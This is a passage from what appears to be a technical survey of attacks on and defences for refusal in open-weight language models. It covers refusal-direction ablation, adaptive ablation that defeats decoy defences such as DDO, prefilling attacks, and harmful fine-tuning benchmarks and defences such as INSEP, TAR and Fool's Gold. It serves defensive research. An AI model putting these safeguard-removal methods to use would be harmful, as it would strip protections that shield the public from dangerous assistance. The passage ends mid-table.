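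In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks the model cannot do. They computed a direction for each kind. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Adding any of the directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the models refused, for instance by citing the law or by saying they didn't understand.

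Removing directions had less uniform effects. Joad and colleagues tested ablation on requests that the models had originally refused. Ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal turned 87.1% of refusals into answers in Qwen, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 81.1% in Gemma 2. Ablating a direction computed from only one kind was much less effective, turning at most 14.1% into answers in Gemma 2 and 39.1% in Llama 3. The researchers conclude that the different refusals share a core of features, with additional features for particular subjects and styles.

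Several of these experiments support the claim that removing a single direction can suppress most refusals. This is compatible with refusal involving more than one direction, for which the cones and the differences between kinds of refusal are strong evidence. An attacker may therefore need to remove only one direction, while a developer who guards only one may leave others for an attacker to remove. A developer may also try to make attackers estimate the wrong r, as Muhamed and colleagues do with decoys.

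### Recognising harm without refusing

The refusal direction might represent a judgement that the request is harmful, or only the tendency to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at the end of the user's instruction with those at the end of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing markers. Activations for harmful requests that a model had accepted resembled those for other harmful requests at the first position, and those for other accepted requests at the second.

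Zhao and colleagues tested whether the two signals have different effects by asking models, after a harmless request, whether the request could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This test distinguishes the signals better than measuring refusals does, because adding either direction makes a model refuse.

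How different the directions look depends on where researchers measure them. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) measured both directions just before the first token of the answer and found them closely aligned, at 0.76 to 0.97 of the highest similarity its estimates allowed. The second study used other models and a different contrast, so the results don't directly conflict. The signals may be separate when the model finishes reading the instruction and mostly merged by the time it starts to reply.

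Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. The harmfulness signal also stays largely unchanged when an attacker fine-tunes a model to accept harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues used this signal to build a detector. On a Qwen2 model, it recognised 75% of harmful requests disguised with persuasion techniques, while a dedicated safety classifier recognised 17.8%. Such a detector could block answers on a hosted model, but anyone who downloads the model could disable it like any other filter. *HARC* (2026) describes an attempt to train the link between harmfulness and refusal into the weights.

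### The remaining knowledge

The success of ablation shows that safety training can leave refusal dependent on a small part of each activation, which an attacker can remove while keeping most of the model's usefulness. The training may still have changed the weights more broadly, since full fine-tuning can change a weight matrix in many independent directions. Abliteration changes each matrix in only one direction, so it blocks a component that refusals depend on but leaves the rest of the safety training in the model and doesn't restore θ₀.

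Safety training did not necessarily create the refusal direction r. Joad and colleagues cite evidence that base models already refuse some requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models, so later training may largely strengthen something that began in pretraining.

Ablation can reveal a capability that refusals were hiding, but it can't add knowledge the model never acquired. If a model learned too little chemistry to give correct instructions, an ablated version may give incorrect ones. Ordinary benchmarks can't establish whether a model has dangerous expertise, since it can keep its exam scores without having any.

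Researchers can sometimes measure a model's hazardous knowledge without changing its weights or activations to remove refusals. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that requiring a single-letter answer suppresses refusals on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Correct answers show that the model has relevant knowledge, but choosing an option is much easier than planning and carrying out a dangerous project.

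Knowledge can also survive training meant to remove it. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a Llama 2 model that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. Their optimised vectors recovered significantly more correct answers than direct questions did, even though the target replies didn't contain the answers. Sampling many answers to the same question also worked surprisingly well. Activation attacks can therefore show that knowledge remains, but if they fail, a different attack might still recover it.

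### Reasoning models

Most of this evidence comes from chat models that answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, text in which it works through the request, and may decide to refuse at any point while writing it.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 requests. They generated five chains of thought for each request and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain varied much less than answers to the same request across all five chains, so the reasoning affects whether the model refuses. In one distilled model (one trained on a larger model's outputs), the first sentence of the reasoning could determine whether the model complied. Two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00.

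Ablation increased compliance in all four models, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. It also degraded performance more, typically reducing scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%.

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of activations and reasoning in a distilled DeepSeek model. Steering the activations while keeping the original chain of thought reversed 39% of refusals. Deleting the chain raised this to 70%, and letting the model write a new chain under steering raised it to 94%. The new chain kept 48% of the effect after steering stopped. For open release, the 94% figure is the most relevant because someone who runs the model controls both its activations and its reasoning.

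Refusal seems much harder to remove by ablation in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that removing a direction measured at the end of the prompt turned only 4% of refusals into coherent answers. Removing a direction averaged over the chain of thought eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that ablation increased compliance in this model, so the two studies differ on how well ablation works. OpenAI trained the model to reason explicitly about safety policies, which may spread refusal over more of the computation.

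Reasoning alone doesn't guarantee such resistance. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), ablating a single direction in Qwen3-14B, another reasoning model, gave a 91% attack success rate. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports that newer releases are not uniformly harder to ablate than their predecessors. A model that resists ablation may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning, an adversarial suffix or ablation of a better-chosen direction.

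### Refusals when a model uses tools

Language models increasingly act through tools, producing structured commands that other software carries out. Rodríguez and colleagues gave eight open models the same harmful tasks as conversation and as tool use. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower when the models had tools and instructions to act. Part of the drop appeared even when the models could see the tools but were told to reply in ordinary prose. The table gives refusal rates for five of the models.

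| Model | Conversation | Tools visible, reply in prose | Instructed to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

The models still represented harmfulness during tool use, since a direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in conversation also separated them fairly well there. But the same signal strength along that direction led to fewer refusals in tool use, and tasks had to look considerably more harmful before the models refused. The researchers measured compliance by checking for the relevant command in tool use and by using an automated judge in conversation, which may account for part of the gap.

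Refusals to use tools were also easier to break than conversational refusals. When a model had refused a task in both settings, making it act took weaker ablation than making it answer. Within 40 steps, GCG broke all the tool-use refusals tested in Llama 3.1 70B and none of the conversational ones. The figures were 92% and 25% for Qwen3 8B, and 25% and 0% for Gemma 4 31B. However, the GCG searches necessarily aimed at different outputs in the two settings.

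These experiments switched off extended reasoning where possible, so they don't show how a reasoning model with tools would respond. But they show that an estimate of b(θ) based only on conversation can be too optimistic, because anyone who downloads a model can connect it to tools.

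## Why seeing the weights does not guarantee the best attack

Someone who downloads a model has every number needed to work out the best response b(θ), but still has to work it out. Undetectable backdoors are an extreme case, because no efficient inspection can find them if the cryptographic assumptions hold. Researchers have recently tried a more modest defense for language models, editing the weights so that the usual way of finding the refusal direction gives a wrong answer. The attacker still sees all the weights, so the OBSERVATION premise holds, but the RESPONSE premise, which requires the attacker to find the best response, is in doubt.

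### Best responses on a budget

Let t be an attacker's budget of time, computing power and expertise, and let A_t(θ) be the attacks that the attacker can find and test against θ within that budget. The attacker's bounded best response is the best of these:

b_t(θ) = the a in A_t(θ) that maximises U(θ, a)

The best attack in A_t(θ) can't be better for the attacker than b(θ), because every attack in A_t(θ) is also in A. Increasing the budget t adds attacks without removing any, so the attacker's payoff rises or stays the same. A newly published method has the same effect.

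The two-safeguard game gives a sense of what a mistake is worth. Suppose the developer releases safeguard B, which attack a defeats with probability 0.1 and attack b with probability 0.8. Let q now be the probability that the attacker studies the weights, mistakes B for A and uses attack a. The expected harm is:

0.8(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.8 − 0.7q

An attacker who never misreads the weights does 0.8 units of harm. If the attacker misreads them with probability q = 3/7, the harm falls to 0.5, the same as when the developer can keep the draw hidden. At q = 0.9, it falls to 0.17.

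Misleading an attacker can therefore help the developer more than secrecy does, but only while the attacker trusts the misleading evidence. An attacker who suspects a trick can ignore the weights, choose between the two attacks at random in the right proportions, and succeed half the time against either safeguard. A developer shouldn't count on keeping harm below 0.5 against someone who knows such tricks exist.

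The developer's choice of safeguard also depends on how easily attackers can recognise each one. If attackers misread A with probability q, the expected harm from releasing A is 0.9 − 0.7q. B is better when attackers misread both equally often. But if they misread A half the time and always recognise B, A is better, with an expected harm of 0.55 units compared with 0.8 for B.

### A game about removing refusals

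Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which Muhamed and colleagues published in September 2026, edits a finished model to mislead abliteration. They describe the contest as a Stackelberg game in which the developer chooses the edit and the attacker, having seen the edited model, chooses how to remove its refusals. Write S(θ, a) for the attack success rate and Q(θ, a) for the quality of the model after the attack. The attacker's payoff is:

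U(θ, a) = S(θ, a) − λ max(0, τ − Q(θ, a)) − c(a)

Here τ is the lowest quality that fully satisfies the attacker, λ is how much the attacker minds quality below τ, and c(a) is the cost of the attack. Suppose τ is 7 on a ten-point scale and costs are negligible. An attack that succeeds 65% of the time but lowers quality to 6.17 is worth 0.57 to an attacker with λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.5 it is worth only 0.24, and the attacker would prefer a gentler attack that succeeds 28% of the time and keeps quality above 7.

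The developer wants a low attack success rate, but its objective also penalizes the edit and any loss of quality in the unattacked model. When several attacks are equally good for the attacker, the researchers assume the attacker chooses the one that is worst for the developer. This is more cautious than the usual convention in security games.

They also define a capability-constrained success rate, which is the highest success rate among attacks that leave the quality at τ or above:

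the maximum of S(θ, a) over all a in A with Q(θ, a) ≥ τ

This excludes attacks that stop a model from refusing by ruining it. The result depends on which attacks are in A. The experiments used three kinds of refusal removal. Standard ablation estimates the refusal direction once and removes it. An adaptive version repeats the estimate for up to eight rounds. The third, Heretic, is an open-source tool that automatically searches for a good weight edit, and it was run for 200 trials.

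All three are tampering, so the attacker has more options in this game than in one limited to prompts. But the attacker doesn't have the model from before the edit and doesn't fine-tune. The attacker does know that the developer used DDO, in keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle.

### How a decoy corrupts the estimate

To the harmful–harmless difference that abliteration measures, DDO adds a second, larger one in a direction that has nothing to do with refusing.

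Each layer contains thousands of units called neurons. A neuron compares the current activation with its input weights and, depending on the match, adds some amount of a fixed output vector to the residual stream. In Llama 3, DDO takes over one neuron with a weak output in each of nine layers. It points the neuron's input weights along the true refusal direction r and its output along a decoy direction u that is perpendicular to r. If a is the component along r of what the neuron reads, the neuron adds:

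sβa²σ(βa) u

The constants s and β set the strength, and σ rises smoothly from 0 for very negative numbers to 1 for large positive ones. With the Llama 3 settings (β = 1.3 and s = 0.46), a value of a = 4 adds 9.5 units along u, while a = −4 adds only 0.05. Requests that strongly activate the refusal direction therefore produce a much larger decoy.

Suppose harmful and harmless activations originally differ by 1 unit along r and 0 along u, so the difference is (1, 0). If the decoy adds 10 units along u, the difference becomes (1, 10), or about (0.10, 0.995) after rescaling to length 1. An attacker who removes this direction removes mostly the decoy.

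The decoy must not be proportional to the refusal signal. If every unit along r came with 10 units along u, the two together would lie along (1, 10), and ablating that direction would remove both. Muhamed and colleagues tried a proportional decoy, and ablation still succeeded 92% of the time. The a² in DDO's formula makes the ratio of decoy to refusal signal vary from prompt to prompt.

The choice of decoy u also matters. Random perpendicular decoys reduced ablation's success rate only from 85.1% to 72.3%. DDO instead simulates the attack while adjusting the decoy, and favours decoys that leave the model's behaviour unchanged after ablation. A run takes about two minutes on one GPU.

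The attacker could in principle read the true refusal direction from the model file, because DDO writes it into the input weights of the neurons it edits. But the attacker would have to know which neurons those are. In the middle layers of three defended models, the attacker's estimate of the direction was almost perpendicular to the true one, so it was little help in finding the edited neurons.

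The researchers tested attackers who ranked neurons by how suspicious they looked, disabled up to 32 in each edited layer, and then ablated the model again. With the two better rankings, attacks succeeded 12% to 17% of the time, compared with 80% for the undefended model. One ranking was based on whether a neuron's two sets of input weights point the same way, as they do in DDO's default version. But the researchers report no test of an attacker who finds an edited neuron and copies r from its weights, which might make estimating the direction unnecessary.

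### The overlap bound

Muhamed and colleagues also prove a limit on how closely the attacker's direction can match the true one. Overlap is 0 when the two are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. For an attacker who removes one direction, the bound is:

overlap ≤ refusal residue / (decoy strength − total residue)

The total residue is the size of everything in the harmful–harmless differences except the decoy, and the refusal residue is the size of the part along the refusal direction r. The bound applies only if the decoy is stronger than the total residue. With a refusal residue of 1, a decoy strength of 10 and a total residue of 2, the overlap is at most 1/(10 − 2) = 0.125. Ablating a direction with that overlap would remove less than 2% of an activation that pointed purely along r.

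A single strong decoy gives no guarantee against an attacker who may remove several directions at once, because the attacker can remove the decoy and still use the other removals against refusal. The developer can plant decoys in k directions, but the paper's corollary shows that a fixed total energy limits each one to at most 1/√k of the original strength. Spreading the energy over four directions halves the strength from 10 to 5, and the bound on overlap rises to 1/(5 − 2), or one third. With these values, the bound exceeds 1 at twelve directions and becomes uninformative, since overlap can never be more than 1.

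Experiments showed a similar trade-off. With one decoy neuron per layer, attacks that removed one direction from Llama 3 succeeded 10% of the time. With four, each responding to a slightly different direction, they succeeded 27% of the time. The success rate of attacks that removed 16 directions fell from 5% to 2%, though a difference that small is weak evidence. A separate test of the simplest version of DDO found much less protection. Attacks succeeded 4% of the time when they removed one direction, 39% when they removed 16, and 79% when they removed 32, which is almost the same as with no defence.

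The bound applies to overlap, which is a geometric quantity. Extending it to compliance requires assuming that compliance rises by no more than some constant times the overlap. The theorem also treats the set of harmful–harmless differences as fixed, but an attacker who ablates the model and measures again gets a new set.

### One estimate and several

DDO reduced standard ablation's average success rate on Llama 3 from 85.1% to 1.8%, and average rates were 8% or lower in five other model families. It reduced Heretic's success rate on Llama 3 from 88.7% to 18%. DDO lowered the unattacked model's score on a broad exam only slightly, from 68.1% to 66.8%.

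The adaptive attack was much more successful. In each round, the attacker keeps all previous ablations, measures the harmful–harmless difference again, and removes any new direction. Against a version of DDO with eight groups of decoys, the success rate was 0% in the first round, 28% in the third, 29% in the fourth and 65% in the fifth. The undefended model's highest rate in the same test was 73%, so the defence lowered the best rate for an attacker who tries several rounds by only 8 percentage points. All eight rounds take 15 to 20 minutes on one GPU.

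Repeated ablation also damages the model, so the attacker's payoff includes model quality. The table applies the capability-constrained measure to the results of each round, using scores from MT-Bench, which rates conversation on a ten-point scale. Circuit Breakers, RepBend and ReFAT are defences that retrain the model.

| Defence | Highest success, any quality | Quality at least 6 | Quality at least 7 |
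|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Circuit Breakers | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| RepBend | 58% | 58% | 43% |
| ReFAT | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| DDO, eight groups | 65% | 65% | 28% |
| DDO, eight groups, separately tuned | 75% | 52% | 31% |

DDO looks much better if the attacker requires a quality of 7 than if 6 is enough. Someone who wants answers to a few refused questions may accept a lower-quality model than someone who plans to distribute the model.

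ReFAT's 0% shows how much the measure depends on the choice of attacks. Repeated ablation always left the ReFAT model with a score below 5, so no attack of this kind met either standard. But Heretic succeeded against the same defence 85.3% of the time, without the degradation that the researchers flagged in some other cases. A developer who considered only repeated ablation would think ReFAT was nearly perfect.

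Under the game's stopping rule, the attacker runs another round only if the expected gain in success outweighs the added damage and use of resources. This rule can mislead an attacker who looks only one round ahead. Against DDO, the fourth round raised the success rate by only one percentage point, so such an attacker might have stopped just before the rate jumped to 65%. But rounds take about two minutes each, so an attacker can run all eight and keep the best result.

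### Hiding the signal or removing it

DDO is one of several recent defences that target the attacker's estimate of the refusal direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the activations that signal refusal with random vectors, then adjusts the parts of the model that read them so they respond as before. *Bait-and-Recover* (2026) describes a similar method that corrupts the signal in one layer and repairs it in the next. Across four models, this second method raised the lowest refusal rate that Heretic could reach from 16.25% to 71.75% on average, but the tests used Heretic's default way of estimating the direction.

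Truong warns that an attacker who has the original model can ablate it instead of the protected version. DDO has the same weakness. This matters less for a model's first release, when only the developer has the unedited version. But Muhamed and colleagues suggest that hosting sites and other distributors could also use DDO on models they share, and the originals of those models may already be public.

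Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, took a different approach. Their method reduces the harmful–harmless difference itself, so there is less for the attacker to measure. It projects activations onto the estimated refusal direction and calculates their separability:

(difference between the two means)² / (sum of the two variances)

If harmful requests average 2 along the direction, harmless ones average 0, and both variances are 1, the separability is 2. Moving the means to 0.1 apart reduces it to 0.005. Shrinking all the activations wouldn't reduce it, because the numerator and denominator would shrink by the same factor.

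At each training step, INSEP picks the harmful and harmless prompts that are easiest to tell apart and adjusts a small set of added weights to make those prompts harder to tell apart. It also trains the model to keep its original refusals and ordinary answers. Otherwise, it could make the prompts harder to tell apart by destroying the model's ability to refuse.

The researchers compared seven defences, INSEP and six earlier ones, against five attacks on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth makes the model continue from an opening that agrees to the request. The overall score is one minus the average harm, multiplied by the model's worst score on coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless questions, and by the share of exam performance it kept. INSEP averaged 0.799, the next-best defence 0.563 and the undefended models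 0.469. When only the most harmful attack on each model was counted, INSEP scored 0.741 and the next-best defence 0.403.

Ranking the defences by harm score alone would have been misleading. Latent adversarial training scored 0.003 for harm on the smallest Llama model, but that model also refused more than 85% of harmless test questions. Truong's method averaged 0.378 overall, below the score for no defence, although it had looked promising in his own tests on two models. The comparison didn't include DDO, which appeared after the researchers had run their tests.

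INSEP doesn't remove all information about harmfulness. On a small Llama model, the chance that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one along the estimated refusal direction fell from 99.7% to 48.8%, about the same as guessing. Another direction still separated the two groups 99.9% of the time. Ablating that direction gave a harm score of only 0.036, compared with 0.395 for the same attack on the undefended model.

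An attacker can have an excellent detector of harmful requests that is useless for removing refusals. The direction that remains under INSEP already separated harmful from harmless prompts at the first layer of the original model, which suggests that it reflects their subject matter and not the decision to refuse. Unlike DDO, which leads the attacker to a false direction, INSEP leaves a real difference between the prompts that doesn't help the attack.

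INSEP's protection also weakens when the attacker searches more token positions. The standard version hides the signal only at the last token of the prompt. Letting attackers search the last five positions raised the highest harm score to 0.328 on one small model, still below the undefended model's 0.795. Training INSEP to cover all five positions lowered the score to 0.133. Brugere and colleagues say their result does not rule out every attack. They did not test attackers who use optimisation to find a new direction in the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did in ordinary models.

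The main comparison also excludes fine-tuning, because it left the defended models about as harmful as the undefended one. After 100 steps of training on harmful examples, the seven defended models had harm scores between 0.705 and 0.790, and the undefended model scored 0.727.

### How long a misreading survives

An attacker who ablates a decoy quickly finds out that the ablation failed, because the model keeps refusing. The attacker can then try something else without the developer knowing, and each new attempt takes only computing time.

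Whether more attempts help depends on how different they are. Suppose that each new method of reading the weights is wrong with probability q, that the errors are independent, and that the attacker can recognise a correct reading by testing it. After m methods, the chance that all of them were wrong is q^m, so the harm in the two-safeguard game becomes:

0.8 − 0.7q^m

For q = 0.9, the harm is 0.17 with one method, 0.56 with ten and 0.71 with twenty. If every attempt has the same mistake, the harm stays at 0.17 however many attempts there are.

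In the DDO experiments, Muhamed and colleagues gave the attacker between 32 and 1,024 prompts of each kind to estimate the direction. The success rate stayed between 6% and 12%, with no upward trend, because the decoy had shifted the average itself and more data only made the estimate of that average more precise. Methods that removed more directions or measured again after each ablation did far better, so an attacker facing this defence gains more from spending 20 minutes on a different method than from using 30 times as many prompts.

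A misreading can last much longer if the attacker can't tell that an attack has failed. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) trains models to give fluent but wrong answers to hazardous requests once someone has removed their refusals. The defence met his criteria in seven of eight models. After ablation, 51% to 90% of those models' answers contained a serious error, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in undefended models under the same attack. An ordinary measure of attack success might count many of these answers as successes, because the model no longer refuses.

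Repeated trials help less here, because generating another answer takes little compute but checking it may require expertise or laboratory work. Combining the most common elements of 64 answers produced a fully correct procedure for 8.3% of test prompts on one 14-billion-parameter model, and for considerably more on some others. With a perfect way to check each element, the first model's rate rose to 41.7%. The protection therefore depends largely on what the attacker already knows or can verify. Like DDO, it also requires that no clean copy of the model is public.

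### Lasting protection and waiting for a better method

A defence gives lasting protection if attackers still fail as they gain computing power and learn new methods. Otherwise, it works only until someone uses a method it doesn't cover. Both kinds of defence can have the same success rate at release, so that rate doesn't show which will last.

A simple, existing method can break a defence. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that abliteration succeeded 80% of the time against SEAM and 76% against TAR, two defences designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. Training an otherwise undefended model specifically to resist abliteration reduced the success rate substantially, from 93% to 49%, but did not stop the attack.

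The strongest reason to expect lasting protection would be an argument that covers every attack a realistic attacker could compute. The cryptographic backdoors have a conditional argument of this kind, but DDO and INSEP do not. DDO's theorem covers only attacks that use a fixed set of measurements and remove a limited number of directions, and its adaptive tests show how much an attacker can gain by measuring again. Muhamed and colleagues describe DDO as a way to make attacks harder, not as a complete safeguard. INSEP has withstood a wider range of attacks, which is better evidence than a single test, but its designers chose those attacks. AI agents can already improve attack algorithms, as they did for suffix search, so they may soon try attacks that the designers left out.

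This matters when a developer chooses between a well-disguised safeguard, B, and a stronger one, C. Attack a defeats C with probability 0.3 and attack b defeats it with probability 0.4, so C allows at most 0.4 units of harm. A developer who tests B against attackers who misread it 90% of the time will measure 0.17 units of harm and prefer B. B remains the better choice as long as attackers misread it more than 4/7 of the time. Once attackers find a method for reading B reliably, it allows 0.8 units of harm, twice C's maximum, and anyone who kept a copy of the model can use that method on it.

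## When the attacker can change the model

Decoys in the weights work only on attackers who need to read the weights correctly. Many attackers don't, because they can control a private copy of the model as well as inspect it. The MOVES premise lets the attacker send any text but requires the model to stay as the developer released it. Refusal-direction ablation violates that requirement. Prefilling, which supplies the opening of the model's answer, and harmful fine-tuning, which trains the refusals away, get around refusals with far less study of the weights.

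### Knowledge and control

Attacks differ in how much they take from inside the model and in how much of the model the attacker has to control.

| Attack | What it uses from inside the model | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | Gradients | The user's message |
| Prefilling | Nothing | The opening of the answer |
| Refusal-direction ablation | Activations | Activations or weights |
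| Fine-tuning | Gradients, which the training software handles | The weights |

Prefilling requires control but no knowledge of the model, whereas suffix search depends on detailed knowledge and hardly any control. Fine-tuning uses gradients, but the attacker doesn't have to understand how the model refuses. Customers can fine-tune a closed model through an API without ever seeing its weights or gradients.

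If a developer could publish a model inside a sealed program that answered requests and accepted prefills and training examples but never displayed the weights, the OBSERVATION premise would fail completely. Suffix search and ablation would become much harder, but prefilling and fine-tuning would work as before. Part of the risk of open release therefore doesn't depend on how much the attacker knows about the model.

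### Prefilling

If an attacker supplies the first k tokens of the answer, written ŷ₁ to ŷₖ, the model begins by choosing the next one from:

p(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

A language model computes the next token the same way whether it chose the earlier tokens or a person typed them in. An attacker can therefore prefill the answer with an agreeable opening. Suffix search has to find text that makes the model likely to produce such an opening, and prefilling skips that step. Both attacks rely on the model's tendency to continue an answer that has begun by agreeing.

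Prefilling violates MOVES if the attacker's set of replies, A, contains only what a user can write in the user's own turn. If A contains every sequence of tokens that the model can process, prefilling is a permitted reply, because it leaves the weights and internal computation unchanged.

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 23 kinds of prefill on 50 open-weight models. Their main test used 179 clearly harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For every request, they wrote five versions of each kind of prefill, 115 in all, and also gave the models 115 tries without a prefill, so the number of attempts can't explain the difference in success rates. They counted an answer as a success only if two automated judges both found it harmful and one of them also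 rated it as strongly helpful.

Among six large recent models, the best single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to four others. When the attacker could try every kind, the success rate was close to 100% for every model except the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, where it was 75%. Some of these models were weak even without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1, for example, gave a harmful answer to 83% of requests within 115 tries.

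The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the prefill. Prefills that expressed generic agreement succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, while those that expressed agreement and mentioned the particular request succeeded 47.1% of the time. More elaborate prefills did better still, so a developer who tested only a stock phrase would badly underestimate the attack. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

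Reasoning gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b some protection. Prefilling its chain of thought succeeded on only 25% of requests, because the model usually went on to explain why it should refuse. Making it skip the reasoning raised success to at least 99%, but most prefills that did this lowered its score on a mathematics test from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points. A prefill written for this model succeeded 92.2% of the time and lowered the score by only 4.8 points. Struppek and colleagues designed it after reading the model's answers to other requests, which a customer with black-box access could also have done.

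Prefilling can compete with ablation, which requires more work. Abliterated versions of gpt-oss-120b and two Qwen3-Next models complied with 98.3%, 91.6% and 78.2% of the requests within five tries, which is close to what the full set of prefills achieved. Another language model then compared the answers for clarity, completeness and depth. For gpt-oss-120b, it rated the prefilled answers higher in 86.9% of cases, but for the two Qwen3-Next models, it rated the abliterated versions' answers higher in 85.8% and 92.2%. Nobody checked whether the answers were factually correct, and most of the requests needed little reasoning, so the results might be worse for an attacker with a difficult technical problem.

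### A game that includes tampering

The definition of a Stackelberg game doesn't limit what the follower can do. We can therefore add tampering to A, as long as we calculate the harm on the altered model. Let a(θ) be the model that the attacker runs after attack a, and let h be the harm that the attacker can do with it. Against an attacker who only wants to do harm, the developer's problem becomes:

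choose the θ in Θ that minimises the maximum over a of h(a(θ))

The developer still moves first and the attacker still sees the move before replying, but the developer's choice may now matter much less. Suppose the attacker in the two-safeguard game gains a third attack, c, which changes the weights and succeeds with probability 0.95 against either safeguard.

| | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|
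| Attack a | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Attack b | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Attack c (tampering) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The attacker will always use c, so the harm is 0.95 whichever safeguard the developer releases. Hiding the draw, which used to reduce the harm from 0.8 to 0.5, no longer helps, and neither does disguising B as A, because the attacker no longer needs to know which safeguard is there.

The choice matters again if tampering is costly. Suppose that attacks a and b are free, that c costs the attacker k in the same units as success, and that the attacker maximises success minus cost:

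- If k is below 0.05, the attacker tampers with either model, and the harm is 0.95.
- If k is between 0.05 and 0.15, the attacker uses a against A, since 0.9 for free is better than 0.95 − k. Against B, the free option is worth only 0.8, so the attacker tampers. A allows 0.9 units of harm and B allows 0.95.
- If k is above 0.15, the attacker never tampers. A allows 0.9 units of harm and B allows 0.8.

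In the middle case, the developer should release A, even though B is better against attackers who can only send text. A safeguard that resists prompts well gives attackers a stronger reason to remove it, so improving that resistance helps only if the safeguard is hard enough to remove.

Sharing reduces that expense for each attacker. If k is 0.3, one person acting alone won't tamper with either model, but ten people who split the cost pay 0.03 each and will tamper with both. In practice, one person often pays the full cost and posts the altered model, and everyone else only has to download it. The developer's other option is to reduce what a successful attacker can get from the model. If removing dangerous knowledge halves the harm from each success, attack c does 0.475 units of harm instead of 0.95, however cheap the attack is.

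### How far fine-tuning goes

*TamperBench* tested 21 open-weight models against eight forms of fine-tuning and one embedding attack. For each model and attack, the researchers ran an automated search over 40 settings, then picked the most harmful result that kept at least 90% of the model's score on a difficult exam. They scored harm from 0 to 1, based on whether the answers complied and how specific and convincing they were.

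For every model, at least one attack within this limit raised the score above 0.74. Combining harmful training examples with a jailbreak was the best attack on 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Fine-tuning all the weights on harmful examples alone averaged 0.82, and the LoRA version, which takes less compute, averaged 0.81. In smaller tests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were about as easy to tamper with as the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

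The limit on lost ability matters because, without it, fine-tuning all the weights of one Qwen3 model for maximum harm reduced its exam score from 59% to 18%. A model this impaired will comply with almost any request but may be unable to help with most of them.

Two of the attacks made the models more harmful even though they used harmless data. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may unintentionally weaken the model's refusals. The leader-follower game doesn't account for such a company, which isn't trying to maximise U or do harm but may serve the altered model to many users.

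### TAR, SEAM and AntiDote

Several groups have tried to solve the larger game by training models that stay safe after tampering. The main difficulty is computing the maximum over attacks a. Finding the strongest fine-tuning attack on a single set of weights θ requires a training run, and the developer would need to repeat it after every small change to θ.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. It starts from a model that already has a safeguard, simulates short fine-tuning attacks on it, typically of 64 steps, and adjusts the original weights to make the attacked copies safer. The objective is:

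minimise over θ: λ₁ × (average over simulated attacks of L_safe(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L_ability(θ)

The first loss is low when the model remains safe after an attack, and the second is low when the unattacked model keeps its abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the two losses. Computing the exact gradient would require tracing how a tiny change in θ affects all 64 steps of the attack. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed addition to the weights, so it can calculate the gradient at the attacked weights and apply it to the original ones.

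The choice of safety loss was crucial. An earlier approach maximised the attacker's training loss, but the model learned to make that loss rise sharply only in the first few steps of an attack, after which it quickly fell again. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about its answers, which eventually blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish.

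The researchers assumed an attacker with limited computing power, such as enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. They reasoned that someone who could afford a large share of the cost of pretraining could instead train a model without safeguards. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where guessing gives 25%. The last column shows accuracy after the attack that restored it the most.

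| Subject | Undefended model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, average after attacks | TAR, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
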